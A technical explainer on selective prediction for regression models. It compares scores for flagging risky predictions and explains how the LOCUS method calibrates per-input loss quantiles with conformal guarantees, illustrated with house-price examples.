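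Barreto and colleagues use the first approach in their main comparison, where they fix α at 10% and move the threshold until the rule accepts about 70% of inputs. They report similar results from adjusting α. Estimation error affects both approaches, so the theoretical advantage may not appear on a particular dataset.

The order also depends on which α the user fixes. In the King County table, the estimated loss quantile at α = 50% is $17,940 for house D and $24,870 for house F, so F ranks as riskier. At α = 10%, the figures are $67,930 for D and $67,210 for F, so D ranks as riskier. Both are below the $70,000 threshold, so the rule accepts both houses, but a threshold between the two figures would accept only F.

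A user might instead want a low quantile for the combined losses of all accepted inputs. Ranking by individual quantiles isn't the best way to achieve this either. If the user accepts A and C, 10% of the accepted losses exceed 2.88. If the user accepts B and C, 10% exceed 3.02, even though B has a lower individual quantile than A. The combined quantile is at most t when the accepted inputs' average chance of exceeding t is at most 10%. The best ranking therefore uses each input's chance of exceeding the lowest combined quantile the user can achieve.

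### When every score gives the same order

The choice of ranking makes no difference if g has no misfit and its errors differ between inputs only in scale. In that case the error at x is s(x)W, where s(x) is a positive scale and W is a random variable with mean zero and the same distribution at every input. Each score then depends on x only through s(x):

- the label variance is s(x)² times the variance of W;
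- the expected absolute loss is s(x) times the mean of |W|, and the expected squared loss is s(x)² times the mean of W²;
- the loss quantile is s(x) times the quantile of |W|;
- the exceedance probability is the chance that |W| is above τ/s(x), which can't fall as s(x) grows.

For normal errors with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4 and a tolerance τ of 3, the exceedance probabilities are 0.3%, 13.4% and 45.3%, and the loss quantiles at α = 10% are 1.64, 3.29 and 6.58. Both scores rank the inputs in the same order, and changing α or τ doesn't alter it. If |W| has an upper limit, though, several inputs may have no chance of exceeding τ, and their exceedance probabilities then tie. The scores also agree under misfit if the misfit is the same multiple of s(x) everywhere, because the errors still differ only in scale.

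Inputs A, B and C break this pattern because B's misfit is five times its standard deviation while A's is zero, and C's errors have a different shape from A's. To check whether real data fit the pattern, a user can divide held-out errors by their estimated scale and compare the resulting distributions across groups of inputs. If they look alike, the user can pick whichever score is easiest to estimate.

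Even when the scores rank inputs in the same order, a threshold on one can be converted into a threshold on another only if the distribution of W is known. If the errors have mean zero and a variance of 4, the chance of an error larger than 3 in size is 13.4% when they are normal, zero when every error is 2 in size, and close to 44% for some other distributions. A variance threshold therefore can't guarantee a particular large-loss rate without an assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

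### Detecting errors beyond a tolerance

In *Beyond the Norms*, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) study how to detect "ε-bad" predictions, those whose error exceeds a tolerance ε (τ here). They call the rest "ε-good". The error can be absolute or relative to the size of the prediction. They show that the most powerful detector flags x when the exceedance probability is above some level γ. No other detector catches more ε-bad predictions for the same share of ε-good ones flagged by mistake.

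This agrees with the exchange argument. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, the best detector thresholds the ratio of x's frequency among bad predictions to its frequency among good ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to p(x)/(1 − p(x)), where p(x) is the exceedance probability, so it rises with p(x). Altieri and colleagues add that no detector can beat chance if p(x) is the same at every input.

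There are two obvious ways to estimate p(x). One is to model the distribution of Y at x and work out how much of it lies more than ε from the prediction. The other is to model the distribution of the error directly. With perfect estimates they would give the same answer, but in practice each makes its own mistakes, so Altieri and colleagues add a step to correct for them:

1. Draw many pairs of simulated errors at x from the estimated distribution.
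2. Apply a function h to each pair, which returns a number between 0 and 1.
3. Average the results and flag x if the average is above a threshold.

If h returns 1 when both errors exceed ε and 0 otherwise, the average estimates p(x)², which ranks inputs in the same order as p(x). Altieri and colleagues instead train h as a small neural network, so that the average is high on training examples with large errors and low on the others. A trained h can partly make up for a poor estimate of the distribution.

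They tested the method on eight public datasets with three tolerances each, over 10 random splits. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means perfect separation. These are the averages for absolute error at the middle tolerance:

| Dataset | Share of bad predictions | Best direct estimate of p(x) | Best detector with a trained h |
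|---|---|---|---|
| Naval propulsion | 1.4% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| Power plant | 9.2% | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Robot arm | 2.2% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Wine quality | 65.2% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Concrete strength | 9.6% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| Building energy | 25.8% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Boston housing | 24.1% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| Yacht resistance | 35.8% | 94.1% | 94.4% |

The trained function helped on seven of the eight datasets, but most of the gains were small compared with the variation between splits. On the concrete data, for example, the gain was 2.4 points and the standard deviation was 8.3 points for both methods. With relative error and a tolerance of 10%, the trained function did worse on the wine data, at 59.6% against 61.8%.

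Some datasets were hard for every method. To catch 90% of the bad predictions on the power plant data, the best detector also flagged about two thirds of the good ones. On the naval data at the middle tolerance, the best detector flagged 9% of the good ones, compared with 19% for the best direct estimate.

All the methods in these tables try to estimate the chance of exceeding the tolerance or improve on an estimate of it. The experiments therefore don't show how much worse the results would be if a user ranked inputs by variance or expected loss instead.

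Altieri and colleagues also found that modelling Y usually worked better than modelling the error directly. But they fitted their error models on g's own training data, which probably harms a model of the error more than a model of Y. Barreto and colleagues, who model the loss, avoid this problem by using separate calibration data, so the finding may not apply to their approach.

### Rankings in later work

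Altieri and colleagues argue that conformal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs, give no information about the chance that the loss exceeds the tolerance at a particular input. Barreto and colleagues estimate the distribution of the loss at each input, then use a conformal step to correct the level of the quantile they take from it.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, allow the user to choose the loss, including squared error and the 0-or-1 loss for errors beyond a tolerance. They also allow some inputs to be more valuable to accept than others, which changes the best ranking. Suppose that accepting a house in town saves a $100 valuation and has a 12% chance of a large loss. Accepting a remote house saves $400 and has a 20% chance of a large loss. The order then depends on what the user wants to limit:

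| What the user limits to 10% | Best score | House in town | Remote house | Accept first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all houses that are accepted and have a large loss | Exceedance probability divided by saving | 12 points per $100 | 5 points per $100 | Remote |
| Large-loss rate among accepted houses | Exceedance probability minus 10%, divided by saving | 2 points per $100 | 2.5 points per $100 | In town |

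When the large-loss rate is limited to 10%, only the part of a house's exceedance probability above 10% counts against it, because accepting the house also raises the number of large losses allowed. If every house saves the same amount, both scores rank houses by exceedance probability. These rankings approach optimality as the calibration set grows. Bai and Jin report that accounting for savings seldom changes the ranking much in real datasets, though it does in some of their simulations.

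*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* ranks forecasts by the predicted percentile of their error among past errors for the same series. This makes series with different units comparable, and the predicted and actual percentiles had rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on series from the collection used for training. But the largest error in a series gets nearly the same percentile whether it is 20 or 2,000, so the score, like a loss quantile, doesn't reflect how large the most extreme errors are. In a few cases, scores based on variance or interval width reduced the mean error more than the percentile score did at the strictest setting, which the paper takes as a sign that they sometimes find the most extreme errors.

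In some applications, the same score works well both for reducing mean loss and for finding large losses. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) tests nine scores for GEARS, a model that predicts how altering genes changes the activity of other genes in a cell. The best score was the gap between the model's prediction for a pair of genes and the sum of their separate effects. It had an AUROC of 99.6% for finding the 10% of predictions with the largest errors, and flagging the riskiest half of predictions by this score reduced the mean absolute error by 38%. The size of the predicted change did almost as well, with an AUROC of 99.3% and the same reduction in error. Scores based on ensembles did much worse.

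The choice of tolerance made little difference in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, which measured how many of the largest errors ensemble disagreement could catch. Whether these were the errors above the 99th percentile or the 90th, ensembles of fully connected networks caught most of them while flagging few predictions, and ensembles of another type had to flag many more.

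## How is a loss quantile estimated and calibrated for each input?

Barreto and colleagues estimate loss quantiles with a method called LOCUS, short for "loss control using uncertainty scores". It fits a model that predicts the distribution of g's loss from the features of a house, then uses the losses of other houses to correct the level of the quantile it takes from that distribution. The correction is the same number for every house. The corrected quantile is the loss-quantile score U_α(x), which the user compares with τ.

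### The steps of LOCUS

1. Run g on the calibration set, compute the realized loss Z for each house, and split the houses at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a *loss model*. For features x it returns F̃(z | x), the predicted probability that the loss is at most z.
3. For each house in the second half, compute W = F̃(Z | X), the position of the realized loss in its own predicted distribution. If W is 0.75, the predicted chance of a loss that small or smaller was 75%.
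4. Sort the n values of W and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the corrected level, t.
5. For a new house with features x, find the loss at level t of its predicted distribution. This loss is U_α(x).

Dollar losses are hard to compare between a cottage and a mansion, but the values of W are comparable, so one correction can be used for every kind of house. If the loss model is accurate, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each kind.

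Suppose the second half contains 19 houses and α is 10%. The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so t is the 18th smallest W, say 0.94. Suppose also that the loss model predicts an exponential distribution for every house, with a mean s that depends on the features. The predicted chance of a loss above z is then e^(−z/s), and the loss at level t is −s ln(1 − t). That comes to 2.30s at the uncorrected level of 0.90 and 2.81s at 0.94. With a tolerance of $30,000, the correction changes one of these three decisions:

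| Predicted mean loss s | Uncorrected bound | U_α(x) | Decision without correction | Decision with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $23,000 | $28,100 | accept | accept |
| $12,000 | $27,600 | $33,800 | accept | flag |
| $14,000 | $32,200 | $39,400 | flag | flag |

The correction can also lower the bounds. If the loss model overestimates the losses, t may be 0.85, which gives a bound of 1.90s.

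With 19 houses, much of the correction is due to chance. Even under a perfect loss model, the 18th smallest value would exceed 0.94 in about 32% of calibration sets. With 1,999 houses, t would lie between about 0.887 and 0.913 in 95% of calibration sets. With fewer than nine houses, the required position exceeds the number of values, so LOCUS sets t to 1. The exponential bound is then infinite, and the rule flags every house. For α = 1%, this happens with fewer than 99 houses.

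### Why the bound holds with probability 1 − α

P(Z ≤ U_α(X)) is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α for a new house. The proof applies the ranking argument for exchangeable losses to W instead of to dollars.

1. Treat the loss model as fixed. The second half of the calibration set played no part in fitting it, so the new house's W comes from the same calculation as the other 19, and all 20 values are exchangeable.
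2. The new W is at most t, the 18th smallest of the other 19, exactly when its rank among the 20 is 18 or lower. If no two values are equal, the probability of that is 18/20, or 90%.
3. The predicted probability F̃(z | x) rises with z, so W is at most t exactly when Z is at most U_α(X). The loss is therefore within the bound with probability 90%.

For other values of n and α, the probability in step 2 is the position divided by n + 1. Because the position is rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability. If F̃ is flat over some range of losses, as it can be when a loss model stores its predictions as a list of samples, U_α(x) in step 3 must be the upper end of that range.

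The guarantee holds even if the loss model is inaccurate or g is poor. It implies that at most a share α of all inputs can be accepted and still have a loss above τ. Across 13 datasets with α at 10%, the median share of test losses within their bounds was between 88.7% and 91.1% for the two standard versions of LOCUS.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new houses, so the bounds from a user's single calibration set may hold more or less often. With 19 calibration houses, about one calibration set in 12 produces bounds that hold for fewer than 80% of new houses. The spread narrows as the set grows. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) notes that methods that split the data in this way also have guarantees for the particular data in hand.

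### Two models of the loss

Step 2 can use any model that outputs a distribution for the loss. One of the two that Barreto and colleagues try is a *mixture density network*, a neural network whose output is a blend of normal distributions. Theirs blends five and has a single hidden layer of 64 units. A technique called dropout switches off each unit at random with a probability of 40%. LOCUS runs the network 500 times on the same house and averages the 500 slightly different distributions.

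The other model, *Bayesian additive regression trees* (BART), adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It draws thousands of plausible sets of trees rather than fitting just one. Barreto and colleagues model the loss as normally distributed, using 100 trees for its mean and 100 for the logarithm of its scale.

A normal distribution fits absolute errors poorly, since they can't be negative and usually have a longer right tail. But calibration can correct a mistake that is the same at every input. Suppose that g has no misfit, that its errors at x are normal with standard deviation σ, and that BART correctly estimates the mean and standard deviation of the absolute error as 0.80σ and 0.60σ. The uncorrected bound is then 1.57σ, and 11.6% of losses exceed it. With a large calibration set, t is about 0.92 and the bound becomes 1.645σ, which is the true loss quantile at every input.

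### Mistakes that calibration cannot fix

Calibration doesn't correct errors in the loss model that differ between inputs. Suppose two equally common kinds of house have exponentially distributed losses with means of $5,000 and $15,000, and the loss model predicts a mean of $10,000 for both. With plenty of calibration data, LOCUS gives every house the same bound, $24,700, so its score doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Losses exceed the bound for 0.7% of the first kind and 19.3% of the second, which averages to the target of 10%.

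Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, demonstrate the same thing in a simulation. Their method is a close relative of LOCUS that starts from an estimate of the loss quantile and corrects it on held-out data. They used simulated data for which they knew the true loss quantile and replaced more and more of it with random noise before the correction. They then looked at the inputs where the bounds held least often:

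| Share of the true quantile replaced by noise | How often the bound held on the worst-served 10% of inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One third | 84% |
| Two thirds | 75% |
| All | 59% |

The guarantee for inputs as a whole held in every row because it comes from calibration. The ranking of inputs comes from the loss model, so checking that about 90% of losses fall within their bounds doesn't show whether the score is useful for flagging.

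Calibration can still change the ranking a little if the predicted distributions differ in shape, because moving from level 0.90 to 0.94 can reorder the houses, just as choosing a smaller α can. In the exponential example, calibration multiplies every bound by 1.22, so the order stays the same.

### Wider bounds where data are sparse

A loss model has little relevant data for a house unlike any in the calibration set. The 500 versions of the predicted distribution may disagree widely for such a house, and averaging them hides the disagreement. Barreto and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the average with a more conservative estimate in sparse regions. For each possible loss z, the variant sorts the versions' values of F̃(z | x) and takes the one at quantile γ(x). A smaller γ gives a lower probability that the loss stays below z, and so a larger bound. If every version is exponential,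 choosing γ = 0.15 is equivalent to using the 85th percentile of the predicted means.

The variant sets γ(x) from the distance between x and its 50th nearest neighbour in the first half of the calibration set. It converts this distance to a scarcity score c, which is 0 at the median distance and 1 at the 90th percentile, and then uses

γ(x) = 0.9 − 0.75 / (1 + e^(−c)).

A house in a typical location has c = 0 and γ = 0.525, which is close to the median version. γ falls to 0.35 at c = 1 and 0.19 at c = 3. In a dense region c is negative, so γ rises above 0.525 and the choice becomes mildly optimistic.

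LOCUS computes the values of W from these adjusted distributions too. If the adjustment raises most of the bounds, the values of W fall, t falls with them, and the bounds come back down. In theory, the variant therefore makes the bounds more cautious in sparse regions and less cautious in dense ones, without making them more cautious overall.

The measured figures don't quite match the theorem. With the adjustment, the median share of losses within their bounds ranged from 90.3% to 92.8%. On the largest dataset, 54,000 records about wave-energy converters, the network's median was 92.3%. The second half of that calibration set has 10,800 records, so by the theorem the average should be less than 0.01 percentage points above 90% if there are no ties. Ties or approximations in the computation probably explain the excess, which makes the adjusted version more cautious than the user asked for.

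### Quantile regression on the losses

LOCUS models the whole distribution of the loss, although the final decision needs only one quantile. A simpler approach is to predict the mean loss at x and multiply it by a common factor chosen on held-out data. The exponential loss model above does this, because s determines the rest of the distribution. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) illustrates how this approach can fail, using data in which the mean absolute error is the same for every input but the quantiles of the absolute error vary. Suppose the loss is always $10,000 for one kind of house and exponential with a mean of $10,000 for another, equally common kind. The true loss quantiles at α = 10% are $10,000 for the first kind and about $23,000 for the second. Scaling the mean gives both kinds a bound of about $16,100, which losses never exceed for the first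 kind and exceed 20% of the time for the second.

*Quantile regression* avoids this by estimating the quantile directly. It trains a model q̂(x) to minimize the *pinball loss*, which for a 90% quantile is 0.9 times the gap between the realized loss and the estimate when the realized loss is higher, and 0.1 times the gap when it is lower. A small increase in the estimate lowers the pinball loss by 0.9 times that increase in the first case and raises it by 0.1 times that increase in the second. These effects balance on average when the realized loss exceeds the estimate 10% of the time, so the best estimate is the 90% quantile of the loss.

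Plassier and colleagues fit q̂ on one part of the calibration set and compute the difference Z − q̂(X) for each house in the other part. They then add the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest difference to every estimate. The proof is the same as for LOCUS, with the differences in place of W. They also consider using the ratios Z/q̂(X) instead and multiplying every estimate by the chosen ratio. Adding a constant never changes the ranking of the estimates, but it can distort the bounds. A $5,000 correction raises a $50,000 estimate by a tenth but doubles a $5,000 one.

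When the user changes α, quantile regression needs a new model, and separately trained models can wrongly put the 95% quantile below the 90% one. LOCUS keeps the same loss model and the same values of W and only picks a different t, so a user can hold the threshold at τ and adjust α to get the right acceptance rate without retraining the model. However, estimating one quantile is easier than estimating a distribution, which matters when there are few losses to learn from.

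Training with the pinball loss also puts too little weight on inputs whose losses are tightly packed around the quantile, a weakness that *Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2025) sets out to fix. At these inputs, an error in the estimated quantile has a larger effect on the chance of exceeding it. Suppose the estimate is $1,000 too low. For a house whose losses are exponential with a mean of $5,000, that chance rises from 10% to 12.2%. For one with a mean of $50,000, it rises only to 10.2%. If f is the density of the loss at its quantile and ε is a small error in the estimate, the squared error in the exceedance probability is about f²ε², while the extra pinball loss is about ½fε². The extra pinball loss therefore grows more slowly with f than the squared error does.

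Chen and Li's remedy is to multiply the pinball loss at each input by an estimate of f, obtained from the gap between two quantiles on either side of the target. They use one part of the calibration set to estimate the weights, another to refine the quantile and a third for the final correction. In their experiments, the chance of the loss exceeding its bound then varied less across inputs. But an accept-or-flag rule needs accuracy most at inputs whose loss quantile is close to τ. If τ is $70,000, a $1,000 error in an $11,500 bound changes no decision, even if it greatly changes the chance of exceeding the bound.

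### The bound as a prediction interval

If the loss is absolute error, Z ≤ U_α(x) means that the true value lies between g(x) − U_α(x) and g(x) + U_α(x). The score U_α(x) is therefore half the width of a conformal prediction interval centred on the deployed prediction. House C in the King County table has a predicted price of $337,830 and a score of $188,920, so its interval runs from $148,910 to $526,750. It sold for $150,000, which is just inside the interval.

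Other conformal intervals are not centred on g's prediction, and their width does not measure g's loss. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles of the price itself. It then measures how far each calibration price falls outside that range, counting distances as negative for prices inside it, and moves both ends outward by the distance in the usual position. The resulting interval contains the price with probability at least 90%, but it is computed without g.

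The difference is large for the invented waterfront houses, which g undervalues by $200,000 and whose prices have a standard deviation of $30,000. If the prices are normal, an accurate interval of the kind Romano and colleagues construct extends $49,300 either side of the true mean. A user with a tolerance of $70,000 who compared it with half the interval's width would accept these houses. The loss quantile of g is about $238,400, so a user who compared the tolerance with that would correctly flag them.

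The user could still get a valid bound on g's loss from the off-centre interval by taking the distance from g(x) to the interval's farther end, which is $249,300 here. This bound is higher than the loss quantile because the interval allows only a 5% chance of a price above its upper end. A 10% chance would have been acceptable, because hardly any of the large errors come from prices below g(x).

Romano and colleagues judged their method by the length of its intervals. With neural networks, the intervals had an average length of 1.40 across 11 datasets, in units of the mean absolute response. Intervals of constant width around a neural network's prediction averaged 2.16, and intervals that scaled with an estimate of the local error averaged 1.81. Short intervals are useful to someone who wants to know the price, but they are not evidence about which of g's predictions to flag.

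The same experiments show why it is useful to correct quantile estimates on held-out data. Intervals from uncorrected neural quantile estimates contained the outcome 88.5% of the time on average. Romano and colleagues also cite earlier work in which nominal 95% intervals contained the outcome well below 50% of the time, depending on how the network was tuned.

### Why the loss model needs held-out losses

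Romano and colleagues point out that the intervals scaled to local error relied on error estimates from the predictor's own training data, where errors are usually too small.

Calibration restores the overall guarantee even when the loss model is fitted to g's training losses, but it can't restore the ranking of inputs. Suppose g's training losses average $10,000 for both old houses and new estates, while its losses on new sales average $40,000 for old houses and $12,000 for new estates. A loss model fitted to the training losses predicts the same distribution for both groups, and raising t widens their bounds equally.

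Fitting a loss model on held-out losses takes a lot of data, though. The concrete-strength dataset that Barreto and colleagues use has 1,030 records. They set aside 412 for calibration and fit the loss model on half of them. Only about 20 of those 206 losses lie above the overall 90% quantile, and the model must learn from these how the largest losses vary with eight features. The other 206 records are used to estimate a single number, t, so an equal split may not be the best use of a small calibration set.

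Cross-validation can supply losses for the quantile model from the training set. The user divides the training set into several parts, trains a new predictor on all but one of them, records its losses on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Plassier and colleagues fitted their quantile model to losses of this kind, which left the whole calibration set free for the correction. The bounds then held more evenly across inputs, but the method required training extra predictors. These predictors are trained on less data than g, so their losses only approximate g's. The guarantee is unaffected because the final correction still uses g's own losses.

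*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) also trains a second model on held-out losses, but with squared error as the objective, so the model estimates the expected loss instead of a quantile. Its inputs can include a variance estimate and a measure of how dense the training data are near x. In one illustration, a Gaussian process, a standard probabilistic model, understated its uncertainty in a gap between its training points. The second model learned from a few observed errors how to convert the understated variances into more realistic error estimates. A user who already has a variance score can likewise use it as an input to a loss model, which learns from the data how much weight to give it.

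### When a separate loss model adds information

Some predictors provide an estimate of their own loss. For example, a classifier that gives a loan a 10% chance of default implies an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies when a separately trained loss model can improve on this estimate.

Suppose the classifier predicts 10% for every applicant. A fifth of applicants are self-employed and default 30% of the time, while the rest default 5% of the time. The overall default rate is 10%, so the classifier is right on average. But its expected squared error is 0.25 for the self-employed and 0.05 for the others. A loss model with access to employment status can learn these two values, whereas the classifier's 10% prediction implies an expected squared error of 0.09 for every applicant.

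The same information would improve the classifier, which could predict 30% and 5% instead. Gollakota and colleagues prove that this connection holds generally for predictions with two possible labels. A classifier is *multicalibrated* if its probabilities are right on average within every group in a large collection, such as all groups that a certain kind of model can identify from the features. A loss model's advantage is the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimates. The best advantage is at most twice a suitably weighted multicalibration error. Conversely, a slightly larger family of loss models always contains one whose advantage is at least the square of that error. The error is weighted because some miscalibration doesn't affect the loss. For example, a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whichever label is true.

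In tests on two public datasets, one about credit-card defaults and one about bank marketing, loss models had a larger advantage where the classifier was worse calibrated. The tests covered six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss model. The advantage was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated, even within subgroups such as those defined by occupation or education.

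This result doesn't carry over to regression, so it doesn't count against LOCUS, whose deployed predictor in the experiments is a random forest. With two labels, the probability of one label also determines the label variance, but in regression a predictor can be exactly right about the average price in every group and still imply nothing about how widely prices vary. A random forest that outputs only a price therefore has no implied loss estimate for a loss model to improve on. If g outputs a distribution, as a Gaussian network does, comparing its implied loss quantiles with those of a separate loss model on held-out data would show whether the loss model is worth training.

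A loss model can also use information that g lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has its patients' medical histories. Similarly, an office with survey reports on some houses could give the reports to the loss model without retraining g.

In regression, g can be improved if the direction of its error is predictable. For example, if g undervalues waterfront houses in the held-out data by about $200,000, adding $200,000 to those predictions removes most of the loss, and the office can then accept many houses it would otherwise have to flag. A predictable loss alone doesn't mean that g can be improved, since the loss may be large only because prices vary.

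## What does the guarantee promise about accepted inputs?

LOCUS keeps the loss of a new input within its bound with probability at least 1 − α. That probability is for accepted and flagged inputs together, but a user who relies on the accepted predictions needs to know how often those miss by more than τ. With α = 10%, the user might hope for any of three statements:

- of all inputs, at most 10% are accepted ones with a loss above τ (the joint statement);
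- of the accepted inputs, at most 10% have a loss above τ (the accepted-set statement);
- at every accepted x, the probability of a loss above τ is at most 10% (the pointwise statement).

Each statement implies the ones above it but not the ones below it. For a finite calibration set, Barreto and colleagues prove only the joint statement for the basic rule that accepts x when U_α(x) ≤ τ.

### The joint bound

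The proof takes two lines:

1. The rule accepts an input only if U_α(X) ≤ τ, so an accepted input with a loss above τ also has a loss above U_α(X).
2. A loss exceeds U_α(X) with probability at most α, so an input is an accepted one with a loss above τ with probability at most α.

Dividing α by the acceptance rate turns this into a limit on the large-loss rate. In the benchmark runs on King County house prices, the tree version of LOCUS accepted 15.8% of houses, so the joint bound allows a large-loss rate of up to 10/15.8, or 63%. The measured rate was 5.0%. Other datasets show similar gaps, with medians over 30 runs:

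| Dataset | Loss model | Acceptance rate | Large-loss rate the bound allows | Measured large-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | trees | 15.8% | 63% | 5.0% |
| Bike rentals | trees | 28.0% | 36% | 1.6% |
| Medical spending | network | 33.1% | 30% | 5.3% |
| Wave energy | network | 52.9% | 19% | 2.3% |

If the rule accepts 10% of inputs or fewer, the bound can hold even if every accepted prediction has a large loss. The tree version's median acceptance rate was below 10% on 10 of the 13 datasets. On the concrete data, the network version accepted nothing in nearly every run. In the typical run where it did accept something, every accepted prediction had a large loss, which is consistent with the joint bound.

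The measured rates in the table are low because the loss model ranks inputs well, but the guarantee doesn't require good ranking. About 30% of all losses exceed τ in these benchmarks, so a rule that accepted a random third of inputs would also satisfy the joint bound at 10%. The large-loss rate among its accepted inputs would be 30%, the same as if every input were accepted.

The proof also requires an acceptance threshold no higher than τ. If a user with a tolerance of $70,000 raises the threshold to $90,000 to accept more houses, the joint bound limits only losses above $90,000. When Barreto and colleagues moved the threshold to accept about 70% of the King County houses, 18.8% of those had losses above τ. That is about 13% of all houses, more than the 10% the joint bound allows at the original threshold.

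### Using the whole joint allowance

At the original threshold, only about 0.8% of all King County houses were accepted and had a large loss, although the joint bound allows 10%. A user who cares only about the joint rate could therefore accept many more houses.

A forerunner of LOCUS, from *Loss-controlling calibration with asymptotic guarantees* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), searches for a threshold that uses up this allowance. It starts from any score, such as an estimated variance, and a finite list of candidate thresholds, and counts the loss of a flagged input as zero. It keeps the thresholds at which the share of calibration inputs with a loss above τ is within the limit, then chooses among them by a rule fixed in advance.

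The guarantee is that, as the calibration set grows, the probability that the joint rate exceeds its limit by more than any fixed margin ε goes to zero. The proof also bounds this probability for finite data. With m thresholds and n calibration inputs, it is at most m·e^(−2nε²). For 100 thresholds, 2,000 inputs and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 0.5%, so a user who sets the limit at 10% can be about 99.5% confident that the joint rate is at most 15%. In tests on 20 public regression datasets, the measured joint rates were close to or below the limit.

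Bai and Jin remove the margin. Suppose there are 999 calibration houses and the limit is 10%. Their rule accepts a new house if, among the calibration houses whose scores are no higher than its own, at most 99 had large losses.

The proof is another ranking argument. Suppose we pool all 1,000 houses and sort those with large losses by score. If the new house is accepted and has a large loss, it must be among the first 100 on this list. Under exchangeability, the new house is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so this happens with probability at most 100/1,000, or 10%. The argument works for any score, even one that doesn't help predict the loss.

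This probability is an average over calibration sets and new houses, and it is still the joint rate at which a house is accepted and has a large loss. If the rule accepts 60% of houses and uses the full allowance, one in six accepted houses has a large loss. Bai and Jin recommend this kind of control for users with a fixed limit on the total harm from errors. For users who want each accepted case to be low-risk, they recommend a different kind, which applies to batches.

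### What the stronger statements need

Barreto and colleagues show that the accepted-set statement follows if the bound is valid at every x, meaning that the loss exceeds U_α(x) with probability at most α at each x, not just on average over inputs. The loss then exceeds τ with probability at most α at every accepted x, and so also on average over the accepted inputs.

Even if the bounds are valid on average, too many accepted inputs can have large losses, because a threshold tends to accept inputs whose bounds are too low. Suppose every house has exponentially distributed losses with a mean of $20,000, and τ is $40,000. Every house then has a 13.5% chance of a loss above τ, so with α = 10% the right decision is to flag them all. Suppose also that the loss model wrongly rates half of the houses as safer than the other half, and that after calibration the bounds are $37,900 for the first half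 and $59,900 for the second. Losses exceed the lower bound 15% of the time and the higher one 5% of the time, which averages to the required 10%. But the rule accepts the houses with the lower bound, and 13.5% of them have a loss above τ.

Barreto and colleagues prove that LOCUS reaches pointwise validity in the limit of a large calibration set. The argument has three steps:

1. If the predicted loss distributions approach the true ones, the values W approach an even spread between 0 and 1.
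2. With α = 10%, the corrected level t therefore approaches 0.9.
3. If the loss model is also accurate at x, U_α(x) approaches the true loss quantile there, and the chance of exceeding it approaches 10%.

Step 3 requires the loss at x to have a continuous distribution with a unique quantile at that level. Under the same conditions, the rule's decisions come to match those made by thresholding the exceedance probability at α.

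These results give no rate of convergence, so a user cannot tell whether 400 or 40,000 calibration inputs are enough. Their main condition is that the loss model converges to the truth, which a model too simple for the data never does. Barreto and colleagues therefore say only that α approximately bounds the large-loss rate.

### Why no method can cover every x

Even a better algorithm would need such a condition. When the features include floor area and exact location, a calibration set almost never contains another house with exactly the features x, so any bound at x relies on houses that are only similar.

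Suppose a method uses 10,000 past sales to give house x a bound of $60,000. A second market is identical except in a tiny neighbourhood of x, which accounts for one sale in a million and where every loss is above $10 million. With probability 99%, a calibration set of 10,000 sales contains none of these houses, so the data can't distinguish the two markets. The method will therefore nearly always give x the same bound as in the first market, although that bound is far too low for the second.

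If a method guarantees 90% coverage at x in every possible market, its bound in the second market must be above $10 million at least 90% of the time. The two markets produce different data only 1% of the time, so the bound in the first market must also be above $10 million at least 89% of the time. We can make the neighbourhood as small and its losses as large as we like, so the method must give x an infinite bound at least 90% of the time, even in an ordinary market. An accept-or-flag rule based on this method would accept any given house at most 10% of the time.

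The argument applies only when the same x almost never appears twice. If the features took only a few values, a user could calibrate separately for each value that had enough data. Without enough repeats, pointwise guarantees need assumptions, such as that similar houses have similar loss distributions.

The statement about the accepted set doesn't have this problem. A rule that accepts 70% of houses will also accept about 70% of any fresh labelled sample, so the user can count how many of the accepted houses have large losses.

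### Certifying the large-loss rate from validation data

Barreto and colleagues propose a certificate based on such a count. It uses N validation inputs that played no part in training g or building U_α. For a candidate threshold, let G be the share of validation inputs it accepts and H the share that it accepts and that have a loss above τ. The observed large-loss rate is H/G. The certificate raises the numerator and lowers the denominator by safety margins:

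certified rate = (H + ε_H) / (G − ε_G),

where ε_G = √(ln(4/δ)/(2N)) and ε_H = ε_G + 2√(ln(2(N + 1))/N).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true large-loss rate is no higher than the certified rate at all candidate thresholds simultaneously. The user can therefore choose the highest threshold whose certified rate is acceptable. The guarantee requires independent draws from one population but holds regardless of the quality of g or the loss model.

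The margins are very wide, though. Suppose N is 2,000, δ is 10%, and a threshold accepts 70% of the validation inputs, none of which has a large loss. The margins are then 0.159 and 0.030, and the certified rate is 0.159/0.670, or about 24%. Certifying a rate of 10% takes about 13,000 validation inputs if no accepted inputs have large losses, and about 56,000 if 5% of the accepted inputs do.

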